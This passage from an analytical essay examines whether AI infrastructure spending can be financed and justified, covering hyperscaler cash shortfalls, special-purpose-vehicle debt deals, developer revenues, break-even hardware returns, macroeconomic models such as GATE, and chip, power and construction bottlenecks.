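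In a report of 30 November 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's compared cash with spending at the same five companies and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* summarises the report, which Bloomberg also covered. The six companies generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, and Moody's expects them to spend more than $800 billion in calendar 2026. The difference of about $156 billion somewhat overstates the shortfall, because cash flow kept rising after June. If the fourth quarter is a little stronger than the first three, the five large companies will generate about $750 billion of cash in 2026 and pay about $50 billion in dividends, leaving them roughly $100 billion short.

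The five companies can easily borrow $100 billion. Moody's estimates that their adjusted debt was about $770 billion in the middle of the year, which is only about one year's operating cash flow. But they had another $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly outside that figure, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. By the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases and other obligations, according to 聯合新聞網. The companies will pay these bills over many years, but the commitments make it harder for them to cut spending if revenue disappoints.

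More of the borrowing now takes place outside the big companies' accounts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic. The largest deal, for $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

1. Investors lend to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction.
2. The vehicle buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years.
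3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, can take over the lease or arrange a sale, and it covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt up to a limit.

At an average interest rate of about 6%, repaying $34.5 billion over five years costs roughly $8 billion a year. Anthropic gets the hardware without paying up front. Broadcom's guarantee makes the loans cheaper. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. The guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the lenders without one also have to wait until the others have been repaid.

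Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The deal is good evidence for that, because investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. It is weaker evidence for later years, because Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take about $690 billion of loans. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as before, it would be liable for about $600 billion, and its guarantee would be worth less to lenders if it could not pay that much.

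### Selling shares and relying on customers

Money raised by selling new shares never has to be repaid, but existing shareholders get a smaller part of future profits. Alphabet announced an $85 billion share sale in June 2026. Meta created a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, then announced a $97.5 billion offering. The two sales would bring in about $180 billion, more than the 2026 shortfall. Raising this much every year would be difficult, especially if investors keep selling their shares when the companies increase spending.

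Customers' commitments bring in little cash at first, but a cloud company can show them to a lender as evidence of future income. At the end of September, Microsoft had $677 billion of commercial business under contract but not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier.

Such contracts are only as reliable as the customers, and a few customers matter a great deal. Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments, and OpenAI plans to buy $856 billion of compute. Neither company could pay these amounts from its present income, so most ways of financing the build-out depend on how much money AI will make.

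### How much the hardware has to earn

The break-even return on hardware is the yearly payment that would repay a loan for its full price. If the hardware costs P, lasts n years, and investors want a return of r a year, it must earn

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For P = $1 trillion, r = 10% and n = 5, that is about $264 billion a year. Of this, $200 billion replaces the hardware and $64 billion pays the investors. If the industry spends $1 trillion every year, it eventually has five years of purchases in service at once and needs to earn 5 × $264 billion, or about $1.32 trillion, a year from them.

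The table gives both amounts for other lifetimes and costs of capital. In each cell, the first figure is the yearly return on a single $1 trillion purchase, and the second is the total for an industry that spends $1 trillion every year.

| Lifetime of the hardware | 5% cost of capital | 10% cost of capital | 15% cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $367 billion; $1.10 trillion | $402 billion; $1.21 trillion | $438 billion; $1.31 trillion |
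| 5 years | $231 billion; $1.15 trillion | $264 billion; $1.32 trillion | $298 billion; $1.49 trillion |
| 6 years | $197 billion; $1.18 trillion | $230 billion; $1.38 trillion | $264 billion; $1.59 trillion |

The total falls when hardware wears out sooner because there is less capital to earn a return on. With a three-year life, the industry has only $3 trillion of equipment in service instead of $5 trillion. But that smaller stock has to earn almost as much. Short-lived chips are risky for their owners because each dollar of working equipment must bring in 40 cents a year instead of 26.

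These sums exclude running costs, which are modest. A one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion to build costs about $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, running $5 trillion of equipment would cost about $120 billion a year. The buildings last longer than the chips, which lowers the return needed from each new site.

The industry needs less than $1.3 trillion of revenue today because it has not yet spent $1 trillion a year for five years. Goldman Sachs assumes that everything the five big companies have invested above their 2022 level was for AI. On that assumption, their AI investment comes to roughly $940 billion for 2024 to 2026. To recover that over five years with a 10% annual return, they have to earn about $250 billion a year before running costs. Some of the hardware is not working yet, so they won't need the full amount until 2027.

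### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Nearly all public revenue figures for the two leading developers are annualised, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The company expected only $4.5 billion of revenue for the whole year, and an operating loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation, according to reporting by The Information cited by Epoch AI.

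Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $47 billion by May 2026, five times its level at the end of 2025. In August, Reuters cited a single unnamed source as saying that Anthropic's figure had passed $65 billion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $25 billion by February. Press reports put it above $40 billion in August, and in late September Axios reported nearly $70 billion, again from unnamed sources. Such a large rise in about six weeks is hard to believe, so one of the last two figures may be wrong or may count something different.

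If the latest reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $135 billion a year. Older, better supported figures put the total at $72 billion. Revenue has grown faster than careful observers expected. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion, and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. It warned that assuming such growth would continue was aggressive. Tenfold yearly growth would have taken Anthropic from $9 billion to about $23 billion by May, but its revenue reached about twice that.

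Compute bills have grown more slowly than this, about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's bill is running at close to $40 billion a year, well below its reported revenue. OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to CNA.

OpenAI's later losses depend on how closely its revenue follows its compute bill, which would reach about $370 billion in 2030 if spending under its plan grows steadily. Suppose each year's revenue, minus all other costs, is just enough to pay the previous year's compute bill. OpenAI would then be $34 billion short in 2026, the difference between its bills of $16 billion for 2025 and $50 billion for 2026. From 2026 through 2030, the shortfalls would total about $350 billion, the difference between the 2030 and 2025 bills. That is roughly twice what Alphabet and Meta together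 want to raise by selling shares.

OpenAI could avoid most of this if its revenue keeps growing quickly. To match a $370 billion compute bill in 2030, its annualised revenue would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year from $70 billion, or 1.8-fold a year from $40 billion. Both rates are far below its past growth of 3.4-fold a year, although growth usually slows as a company gets larger.

### Is it a bubble?

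Sceptics have good reason to distrust some of the industry's reported income. In a July 2026 report, Moody's described a "circular AI ecosystem", according to a CNBC article in Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality*. Cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on computing from the same cloud companies. The cloud companies count these payments as revenue, and the contracts add to the backlog that supports more borrowing.

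The investments also affect reported profits. Amazon earned $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains outside its ordinary business, mainly on its stake in Anthropic. Amazon can't spend those gains on a data centre unless it sells shares or borrows against them, and the gains can reverse. Alphabet's net income fell by about a quarter in the third quarter, largely because of losses on its equity investments.

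But a circular deal is harmful only if the money doesn't come back from outside the circle. Businesses and consumers pay for Claude and ChatGPT, and Anthropic's customers seem to pay it more than its whole compute bill. OpenAI still needs investors to cover part of its costs, so the objection is stronger for OpenAI.

Depreciation is a more serious worry. Alphabet generally depreciates its servers over six years, so after three years a server is still on the books at half its original price. If chips lose value as Cottier and colleagues estimated, its market value by then is only about 38% of that price. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, the blogger Philipp Dubach compares the build-out to a debt-financed takeover and asks what would happen if the cost of running models fell a hundredfold before companies had written off their equipment. Unless usage rose by about as much, the owners of old chips would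 earn far too little to repay their loans.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) observes that usage has so far risen faster than costs have fallen. Customers wanted more computing in 2026 than the industry could sell, which is evidence against a glut. Sean Hwang, an analyst at Moody's, said the large cloud companies would have invested more that year if suppliers could have delivered enough memory chips, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026).

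The cloud businesses' returns are also larger than the two developers' revenue suggests. In the third quarter, sales grew 39% at Amazon's AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Their combined sales reached an annual rate of about $440 billion, some $157 billion more than a year earlier. AWS and Google Cloud each kept more than a third of their sales as operating profit, after depreciation. Part of the growth came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and part from Google's sales of TPU systems. But the extra $157 billion a year is still of the same order as the $250 billion that the hardware bought since 2024 needs to earn, and it doesn't include Meta's gains from better advertising.

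"Bubble" is therefore too strong a word for the spending of 2026. But full data centres show that customers want today's capacity at today's prices, which is limited evidence about whether they will want several times as much in 2029. Hwang expects the question to shift in 2028 and 2029 from demand within the technology industry to how much AI developers can earn from businesses, which will pay only if AI makes them more productive. In his view it is still unclear whether this will happen within a couple of years or take longer than a decade.

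### How many more years of fast growth

The table shows roughly how much outside money the five companies would need, based on their accounts, if their capital spending grew by 70% or 100% a year from $800 billion in 2026. This assumes that their operating cash flow is $750 billion in 2026 and then grows 25% a year, a rate between Epoch AI's trend and the growth in the first nine months of 2026.

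| Year | Operating cash flow | Spending at 70% growth | Shortfall | Spending at 100% growth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $6.4 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

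The known sources of outside money might supply about $900 billion a year. That would take all of the $450 billion of bonds that JPMorgan expects in 2027, share sales as large as Alphabet's and Meta's every year, and about $280 billion a year through special purpose vehicles, if the Broadcom plan stays on schedule. This estimate is generous, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others want money from the same investors. The $900 billion would be enough for 2027 at either growth rate. In 2028 it would fall about $200 billion short at 70% growth and more than $1 trillion short at 100%, and in 2029 it would fall far short. A stronger bond market or the companies' cash reserves could make up the $200 billion gap in 2028.

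Faster growth in income would not delay a shortfall for long. If operating cash flow grew 50% a year, twice as fast as in the table, the companies could comfortably cover their 2028 spending at 70% growth, but they would still be $1.4 trillion short in 2029.

AI hardware could in principle pay for its own successors, but fast growth would require it to earn far more than its cost of capital. If hardware earns exactly its 10% cost of capital and its owners reinvest every dollar, their spending can grow only 10% a year. To fund 70% growth from its own earnings, each $1 trillion of hardware would have to earn about $750 billion a year for five years, recovering its purchase price in 16 months. For 100% growth, it would have to earn just over $1 trillion a year. No cloud company has reported returns like these on its whole stock of hardware.

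Lenders and analysts expect spending growth to slow at about the time implied by this calculation. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* projects negative free cash flow at six companies, including SpaceX, in 2026 and 2027, and no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that growth in capital spending will slow in 2028. JPMorgan expects AI investment almost to double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, and then to level off. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the analysts' consensus forecast stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

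However, analysts have been poor at forecasting this. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). The plateau they forecast starting in two years may partly reflect how rarely companies give guidance that far ahead. SpaceX, for one, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

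Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and to fall in fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028. It intends to finance its growth that year without outside money. Oracle has less room to borrow than the other four companies. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026, according to IT-Online, and in July Moody's rated it only two notches above junk, with a negative outlook. Its plan is probably more useful for understanding how financial pressure stops spending growth than for predicting when Microsoft or Alphabet will stop increasing their spending.

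If total spending leveled off at $1.2 trillion a year, that would also limit what one model could cost. After five years, the companies would have $6 trillion of equipment, and using it would cost them about $1.6 trillion a year at a 10% cost of capital. A three-month training run that used every chip they owned would cost about $400 billion, or just under 1% of US GDP in 2031 if the economy grows 5% a year.

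## Could spending a large share of GDP on AI be worth it?

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. A model built by Epoch AI, run on its default settings, predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027 alone. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) cite both figures and consider 23% growth extremely unlikely, although they work with the model themselves. The industry already spends too much if Acemoglu is right, but spending several times as much would be sensible if the model is even roughly right.

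### What the rest of the economy would give up

Whatever a country spends on AI is unavailable for consumption or other investment. American companies and households invest about $5.5 trillion a year in buildings, equipment and software, according to Wachter and Wachter. The table compares three levels of AI spending with that total. Its last column uses the break-even figure of $1.32 in yearly earnings for every dollar of yearly spending, based on hardware that lasts five years and a 10% return.

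| Yearly AI spending as a share of US GDP | Amount | Share of US private fixed investment | What AI must earn each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $330 billion | 6% | 1.3% of GDP |
| 5% | $1.65 trillion | 30% | 6.6% of GDP |
| 20% | $6.6 trillion | 120% | 26% of GDP |

The US can spend 1% of GDP on AI without much trouble and, according to Goldman Sachs, already spends 1.8%. At 5%, AI would take up almost a third of private investment. At 20%, Americans would have to consume less even if they stopped building houses and factories.

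Cancelling other investment would also damage the rest of the economy. Wachter and Wachter assume that capital outside AI loses 7% of its value each year. Given their assumptions about how output depends on capital, one year without replacing that capital would cut output outside AI by about 2.4%.

A country can put off this choice by borrowing abroad and importing chips, but the world as a whole can't. About 27% of world output goes into investment of all kinds, according to the International Monetary Fund projection that Martens uses.

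These limits rule out a single training run that costs the whole of current GDP. Stockpiling chips over many years would not help much, because they lose value each year. If hardware loses 25% of its value a year and the economy does not grow, a country that spends 10% of GDP on hardware every year will never own hardware worth more than 40% of GDP. To own hardware worth a full year's GDP, it would have to spend 25% of GDP every year, and a three-month run on all that hardware would use up only about 7% of GDP. For such a run to cost $33 trillion, which is today's GDP, the economy would have to be about 14 times its present size.

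### Cotra's 1% ceiling

Ajeya Cotra, whose 1% threshold Cottier borrowed for his projections, assumed a much lower limit. In her 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, she asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The answer depended on how much compute this would take, how fast chips and algorithms would improve, and how much anyone would pay. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

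She based the ceiling on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Her 1% is more than twice the share of GDP that either that project or Apollo took at its peak. She also expected the rapid growth of the early 2020s to end. In 2020 she guessed that the largest unpublished run had cost between $2 million and $8 million, according to passages that Hadshar quotes from the report. She forecast $1 billion for 2025, so spending would have to roughly triple each year until then and grow only 1.4-fold a year afterwards.

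Cotra's figure for 2025 was good, at most about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, the largest known training run of that year. The highest documented cost has kept roughly doubling every year, so the slowdown she expected has not arrived on schedule. On her path, a run would cost 1% of US GDP in about 2043 if the economy grows 2.1% a year after inflation. If costs instead start at $1 billion in 2026 and grow 2.4 times a year, they would reach that share in about 2033.

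The ceiling on spending has its largest effect late in the century. By then, chips and algorithms have stopped improving in Cotra's model, and *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out that affordable compute can grow only as fast as GDP.

The atomic bomb and the Moon landings earned no money, but human-level AI would be very profitable, as Scott Alexander wrote in an Astral Codex Ten essay excerpted as *Manhattan Project*. He wondered how much companies might then be willing to pay. During the Railway Mania, investors hoping for a profit spent far more than 1% of national output, but they spread their money over many lines. A single AI model is a much riskier investment because a competitor can overtake it within months.

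Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP may even be too high for a private developer. That is $330 billion today, and OpenAI's July plan implies spending about $370 billion on all its computing in 2030. No company has come close enough to the ceiling to test it. Because the ceiling is based on past projects, it also cannot show whether spending more would be worth it.

### What investors must believe

Wachter and Wachter start from what companies are spending and work out what they must expect in return. The model has two sectors, AI and everything else. In each, output Y depends on productivity z and capital K:

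Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

AI productivity stays the same in most years, but an occasional boom multiplies it. The other sector has no booms. AI companies buy hardware until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover 25% depreciation and a 15% return. With this formula, the amount of hardware they want rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity triples, they want three times as much.

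The size of the boom then follows from the companies' accounts:

1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced the 25% of their hardware that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 through 2027 they will have invested $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027.
3. Suppose a boom multiplies productivity by B. In the first year the companies replace $155 billion of old hardware and expand their stock from $620 billion to B × $620 billion. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock.
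4. Setting the cost of all this equal to $2,452 billion gives B = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7.

The companies are therefore behaving as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. The result does not depend on the 15% return, which cancels out as long as it is the same before and after the boom. It also does not depend heavily on the 2027 estimate, since B would still be 2.4 if spending that year only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026.

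For later years, the model relies much more on assumption. It assumes a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and the same chance again in 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table are not estimates from data. The last column is calculated from the model's equations and leaves out ordinary growth in the rest of the economy.

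| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment after 2030 | Investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5 points | 8% | $0.44 trillion | 1.7% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20 points | 19% | $1.19 trillion | 4.1% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% | $3.19 trillion | 8.4% |

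In the moderate scenario, spending falls to $441 billion a year, 60% below the estimate for 2027, even though investors are right about AI. This is because companies that have caught up with the boom only need to replace old hardware. Spending keeps growing only if more booms follow, each as large as the first.

The same equations give the share of the economy's output that AI would have to produce to justify other levels of spending. When the AI sector is not growing, it spends about 21% of its output on replacing hardware. Spending 1% of GDP therefore makes sense once AI produces about 5% of the economy's output, and spending 5% makes sense at about 24%. Spending 20% would make sense only if AI produced nearly all output. A growing sector spends a larger share of its output on hardware, so if AI's output were rising 30% a year, spending 20% of GDP would make sense with AI at about 44% of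 the economy.

Even in Amodei's vision, AI investment would settle at around 14% of GDP, short of 20%, once growth settles down. He has predicted millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work many times faster than people. Wachter and Wachter represent this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Reaching that output takes one more boom than the singularity scenario, and AI would then produce about 63% of all output in the model.

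The model also leaves out the limit on total investment, because it assumes investors around the world supply as much money as the AI sector wants at a fixed rate of return. If a boom came in 2029 and nothing delayed construction, AI companies would want to invest $5.8 trillion that year, more than the whole US private sector invests now. Wachter and Wachter recognise that this is unrealistic, so they assume companies close only a third of the gap each year.

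### Are the investors right?

The factor of 2.7 reflects what investors believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and cite the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Applied to telecom investment in 1999, the same method would have implied a large rise in productivity, shortly before investors lost much of the money. The calculation shows how much productivity would have to rise for the spending to pay off, but it adds no evidence that productivity will rise that much.

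Companies may also overspend because they are racing for a market that will go mostly to the winner. Each can reasonably invest as if it might win, although they cannot all win. Martens compares this to a game of chicken, in which nobody wants to slow down first and shareholders punish anyone who does. Wachter and Wachter treat each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Even then, to justify its own spending, a company must believe that AI productivity will multiply by a factor that ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The test does not show that the companies' combined spending makes sense, because much of the hardware will have been wasted if only some of them survive.

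Another problem, which Wachter and Wachter barely discuss, is that the people who decide to invest may not bear the losses. Consider a $100 billion data centre that has a 30% chance of earning $250 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected income is $75 billion, so it is a bad investment. Now suppose shareholders put in $40 billion and lenders provide the other $60 billion without interest. The shareholders have a 30% chance of keeping $190 billion, which is worth $57 billion to them, so they go ahead.

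Lenders who understood the risk would demand $200 billion if the project succeeded, and the shareholders would then no longer want it. So debt leads to overspending only when lenders misjudge the risk or someone else guarantees the loan. Broadcom's guarantee of $30 billion of debt for Anthropic's hardware leaves the risk in place but gives lenders less reason to examine it. These amounts are still small compared with the industry's total spending. Most of that spending has come from the cash of profitable companies, whose own shareholders would bear any loss.

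The figure of 2.7 could also underestimate the boom, because cautious managers may invest less than they should, and a company with little competition may hold back capacity to keep prices high. But overestimation seems the greater danger at present, because the companies are racing each other and borrowing a growing share of the money.

### Can productivity keep up with the bill?

In 2024 Acemoglu based his estimate on tasks instead of investment, using the share of work AI was likely to affect and how much cheaper it would make that work. According to Wachter and Wachter, he concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Martens gives Acemoglu's figure as 0.5% and contrasts it with an estimate of nearly 10% from economists at Goldman Sachs. Most of the gap comes from Acemoglu's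 cautious assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how much money it will save, and whether it will create new kinds of work.

If Acemoglu's estimate is right, AI would add too little to the economy to justify even today's spending of about $1 trillion a year. That spending eventually has to bring in $1.32 trillion a year. If AI companies and their suppliers keep half the benefit, AI has to add $2.64 trillion a year to the economy. The advanced economies together produce about $75 trillion, so their output would have to be 3.5% higher than without AI. That is five times the productivity gain Acemoglu estimates and well above the 2% he treats as an upper limit for the effect on US GDP.

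Martens makes a similar calculation. He supposes that AI makes 90% of the economy 3% more productive, which adds 2.7% to GDP. To recover $1 trillion of investment from this gain, AI companies would need an economy of $37 trillion if they kept all of it. If they kept half, they would need an economy of about $74 trillion (he writes $72 trillion), almost the whole output of the advanced economies. He therefore calls $1 trillion "a credible choke-point".

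This is too strict for a single purchase, because it compares the full price of the hardware with only one year's gain. Spread over five years, the cost is $264 billion a year. If companies kept half the benefit, a 0.7% rise in the advanced economies' output would be enough, provided it lasted as long as the hardware. Spending $1 trillion every year requires a 3.5% rise, but output then only has to stay at that higher level, without rising further.

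Martens's argument is much stronger against spending that keeps multiplying. If the industry's spending doubles every year, the benefit must eventually double every year too. Productivity growth of 3% a year, which he says would already be twice the recent rate, could not match that for long.

Weak productivity figures today do not rule out large benefits later. Martens cites research on computer software by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that companies first spend heavily on reorganising their work, which lowers measured productivity before the benefits arrive. AI may follow the same pattern. Wachter and Wachter accept that the boom they describe is visible in investment data but not yet in productivity data. However, a long delay would hurt today's investors even if the benefits were eventually large, because chips bought in 2026 will be nearly worthless by the mid-2030s and their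 owners need the income before then.

### When AI enlarges the economy that pays for it

Acemoglu and Martens treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper. If AI could do most of the work itself, the economy would gain workers as fast as it could build chips, and the larger economy could pay for more chips. Epoch AI built its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, to study this loop. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three stages:

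1. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Some of this compute trains AI systems, and more training lets them do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs them as digital workers.
3. Digital workers, people, equipment and natural resources together produce output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

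An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, aiming to maximise everyone's consumption over time, with future consumption counting for somewhat less. The planner therefore gives up consumption now only if this adds enough consumption later.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, says that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world GDP. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately spends 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put the best level for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, which would take almost everything the world invests.

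Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by one year could be worth up to that much. As a crude test, suppose a planner's extra spending would bring automation forward by a year if full automation is possible, and would be wasted if it is not. Spending 1% of world GDP, about $1.1 trillion, is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 2%. Spending 5% requires a chance of 11%, and spending 20% requires 44%. A private investor would need much better odds, because customers and competitors would take a large part of the benefit.

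In GATE, world output may grow more than 20% a year well before full automation, when AI can do 30% of tasks. The tasks that only people can do held back growth less than Potlogea and Ho had expected; they had thought this bottleneck would prevent such rapid growth. They then added three restraints: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot move to other jobs. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

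Even with restraints on investment, the model's investment was far higher than actual investment. Accounting for research benefits that go to others hardly changed the model's figure for 2025. When Potlogea and Ho also assumed a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, the figure fell to about 15% of world output. Actual AI investment in 2026 is about 0.9%.

Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may be following one another. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. An error in the model seems more likely, since it overestimates investment in its first year more than tenfold. That makes it poor evidence about how much to invest in the next year.

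Several assumptions raise the result. GATE assumes that enough compute can eventually automate any task, and that software can replace people in physical work without robots. It leaves out the supply of training data. It makes rapid construction more expensive but does not model power supply or chip factories in detail. It also has no competing companies, prices or wages, so it describes what a well-informed world government might choose rather than what would be profitable. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts were astonished by GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027, about eleven times the recent US rate.

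Other critics think the model is too cautious. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, which AI might speed up, and the possibility that AI systems could improve their own software so quickly that they hardly need more chips. Such rapid improvement would make AI more valuable but would not necessarily justify spending more on hardware.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published through Open Philanthropy in 2023, contains a similar loop between automation, output and investment. In his model, the user sets the rules for spending, whereas GATE calculates the best amount for its planner to spend. Davidson's model can therefore show what a given level of spending would achieve, but not whether it would be worthwhile.

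### If a government pays for strategic reasons

A government does not need to profit from AI if it believes that falling behind would be dangerous. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to step in once enough scientists agree that very capable AI is close. He compares this to the atomic bomb, which most officials ignored until physicists had gathered enough results. Martens writes that the United States and China are in an AI arms race that neither can leave, whatever it costs.

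Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US government project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. This assumes that the project has strong political support, pools private computing resources, and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The run would use 400 times the compute of Grok 4. It would cost almost $200 billion at Grok 4's price per operation, although newer chips would make it cheaper. Even a project this large would take less than 1% of GDP, which is below Cotra's ceiling.

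The strategic case for spending more depends on how much harm it would prevent. Suppose losing the AI race would cost a country the equivalent of one year's GDP. Spending 1% of GDP is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing by more than one percentage point, and spending 20% only if it lowers the chance by more than 20 points. Nobody can measure the harm or the change in the odds, so a government that is frightened enough can justify almost any amount. Its rival can make the same calculation. If both then spend 5% of GDP, neither gains an advantage, and both give up whatever else the money could have bought.

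Governments face the same limit on total output as companies, although they can use taxes to force people to consume less. A government might also press chip makers to accept lower profits, so that the same share of GDP would buy more computing. But 1% of US GDP is about a third of what the world invested in AI in 2026. If a government suddenly spent this much on top of private investment, it would get many of its chips by outbidding companies or taking over their orders, at least until suppliers could make more.

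## Can enough chips, power and data centres be built?

Chip makers and data-centre builders have so far met most of the growth in spending. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much faster growth looks unlikely before 2028, because customers have already reserved most of the memory chips that factories can make until then. Much of any extra spending in 2027 would therefore raise prices instead of adding computers.

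### From an order to a working data centre

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the three production lines an AI chip depends on. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, produces the processors on silicon discs called wafers. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on one base. Server makers build the finished chips into racks, which need a data centre with a grid connection.

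A developer can buy more computing power quickly only where this supply chain has spare capacity. Most of the waits in the table come from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* and its 2025 analysis of lead times. The installation time comes from the cloud company CoreWeave.

| What the developer or its suppliers need | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips from existing production | About 6 months |
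| Installation of delivered chips | A few weeks to 3 months |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years |
| A site that draws a gigawatt or more | 2 to 3 years |
| More output from an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |
| A very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Large transformers | Up to 2 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the US grid | About 5 years |
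| A long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

Many of these waits overlap, so a project takes about as long as its slowest part. Companies can also shorten some of them. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Expanding a chip factory is harder to speed up. The machines arrive 12 to 18 months after they are ordered, and engineers then need time to install them and raise the share of chips that work.

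Paying for the chip factories is the easier part. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could cover the last three years of that spending. TSMC said it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports.

Suppliers hesitate to expand because a new factory has to earn money for decades, and they remember earlier booms. In the early 2000s, gas turbine makers expanded to meet a surge in electricity demand that never came, and the spare capacity almost bankrupted them. The Dwarkesh Podcast post argues that AI companies could persuade suppliers to expand by paying more. The three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years. If customers paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion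 would cover 20 years of the makers' capital spending at current rates. Data centre owners could afford the higher price because power generation accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost.

That argument is good for the 2030s but weaker for 2027, because suppliers need years to build a factory, however well they are paid. Workers may also be scarce. The 1.2-gigawatt site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had a construction workforce of more than 5,000. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians.

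### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

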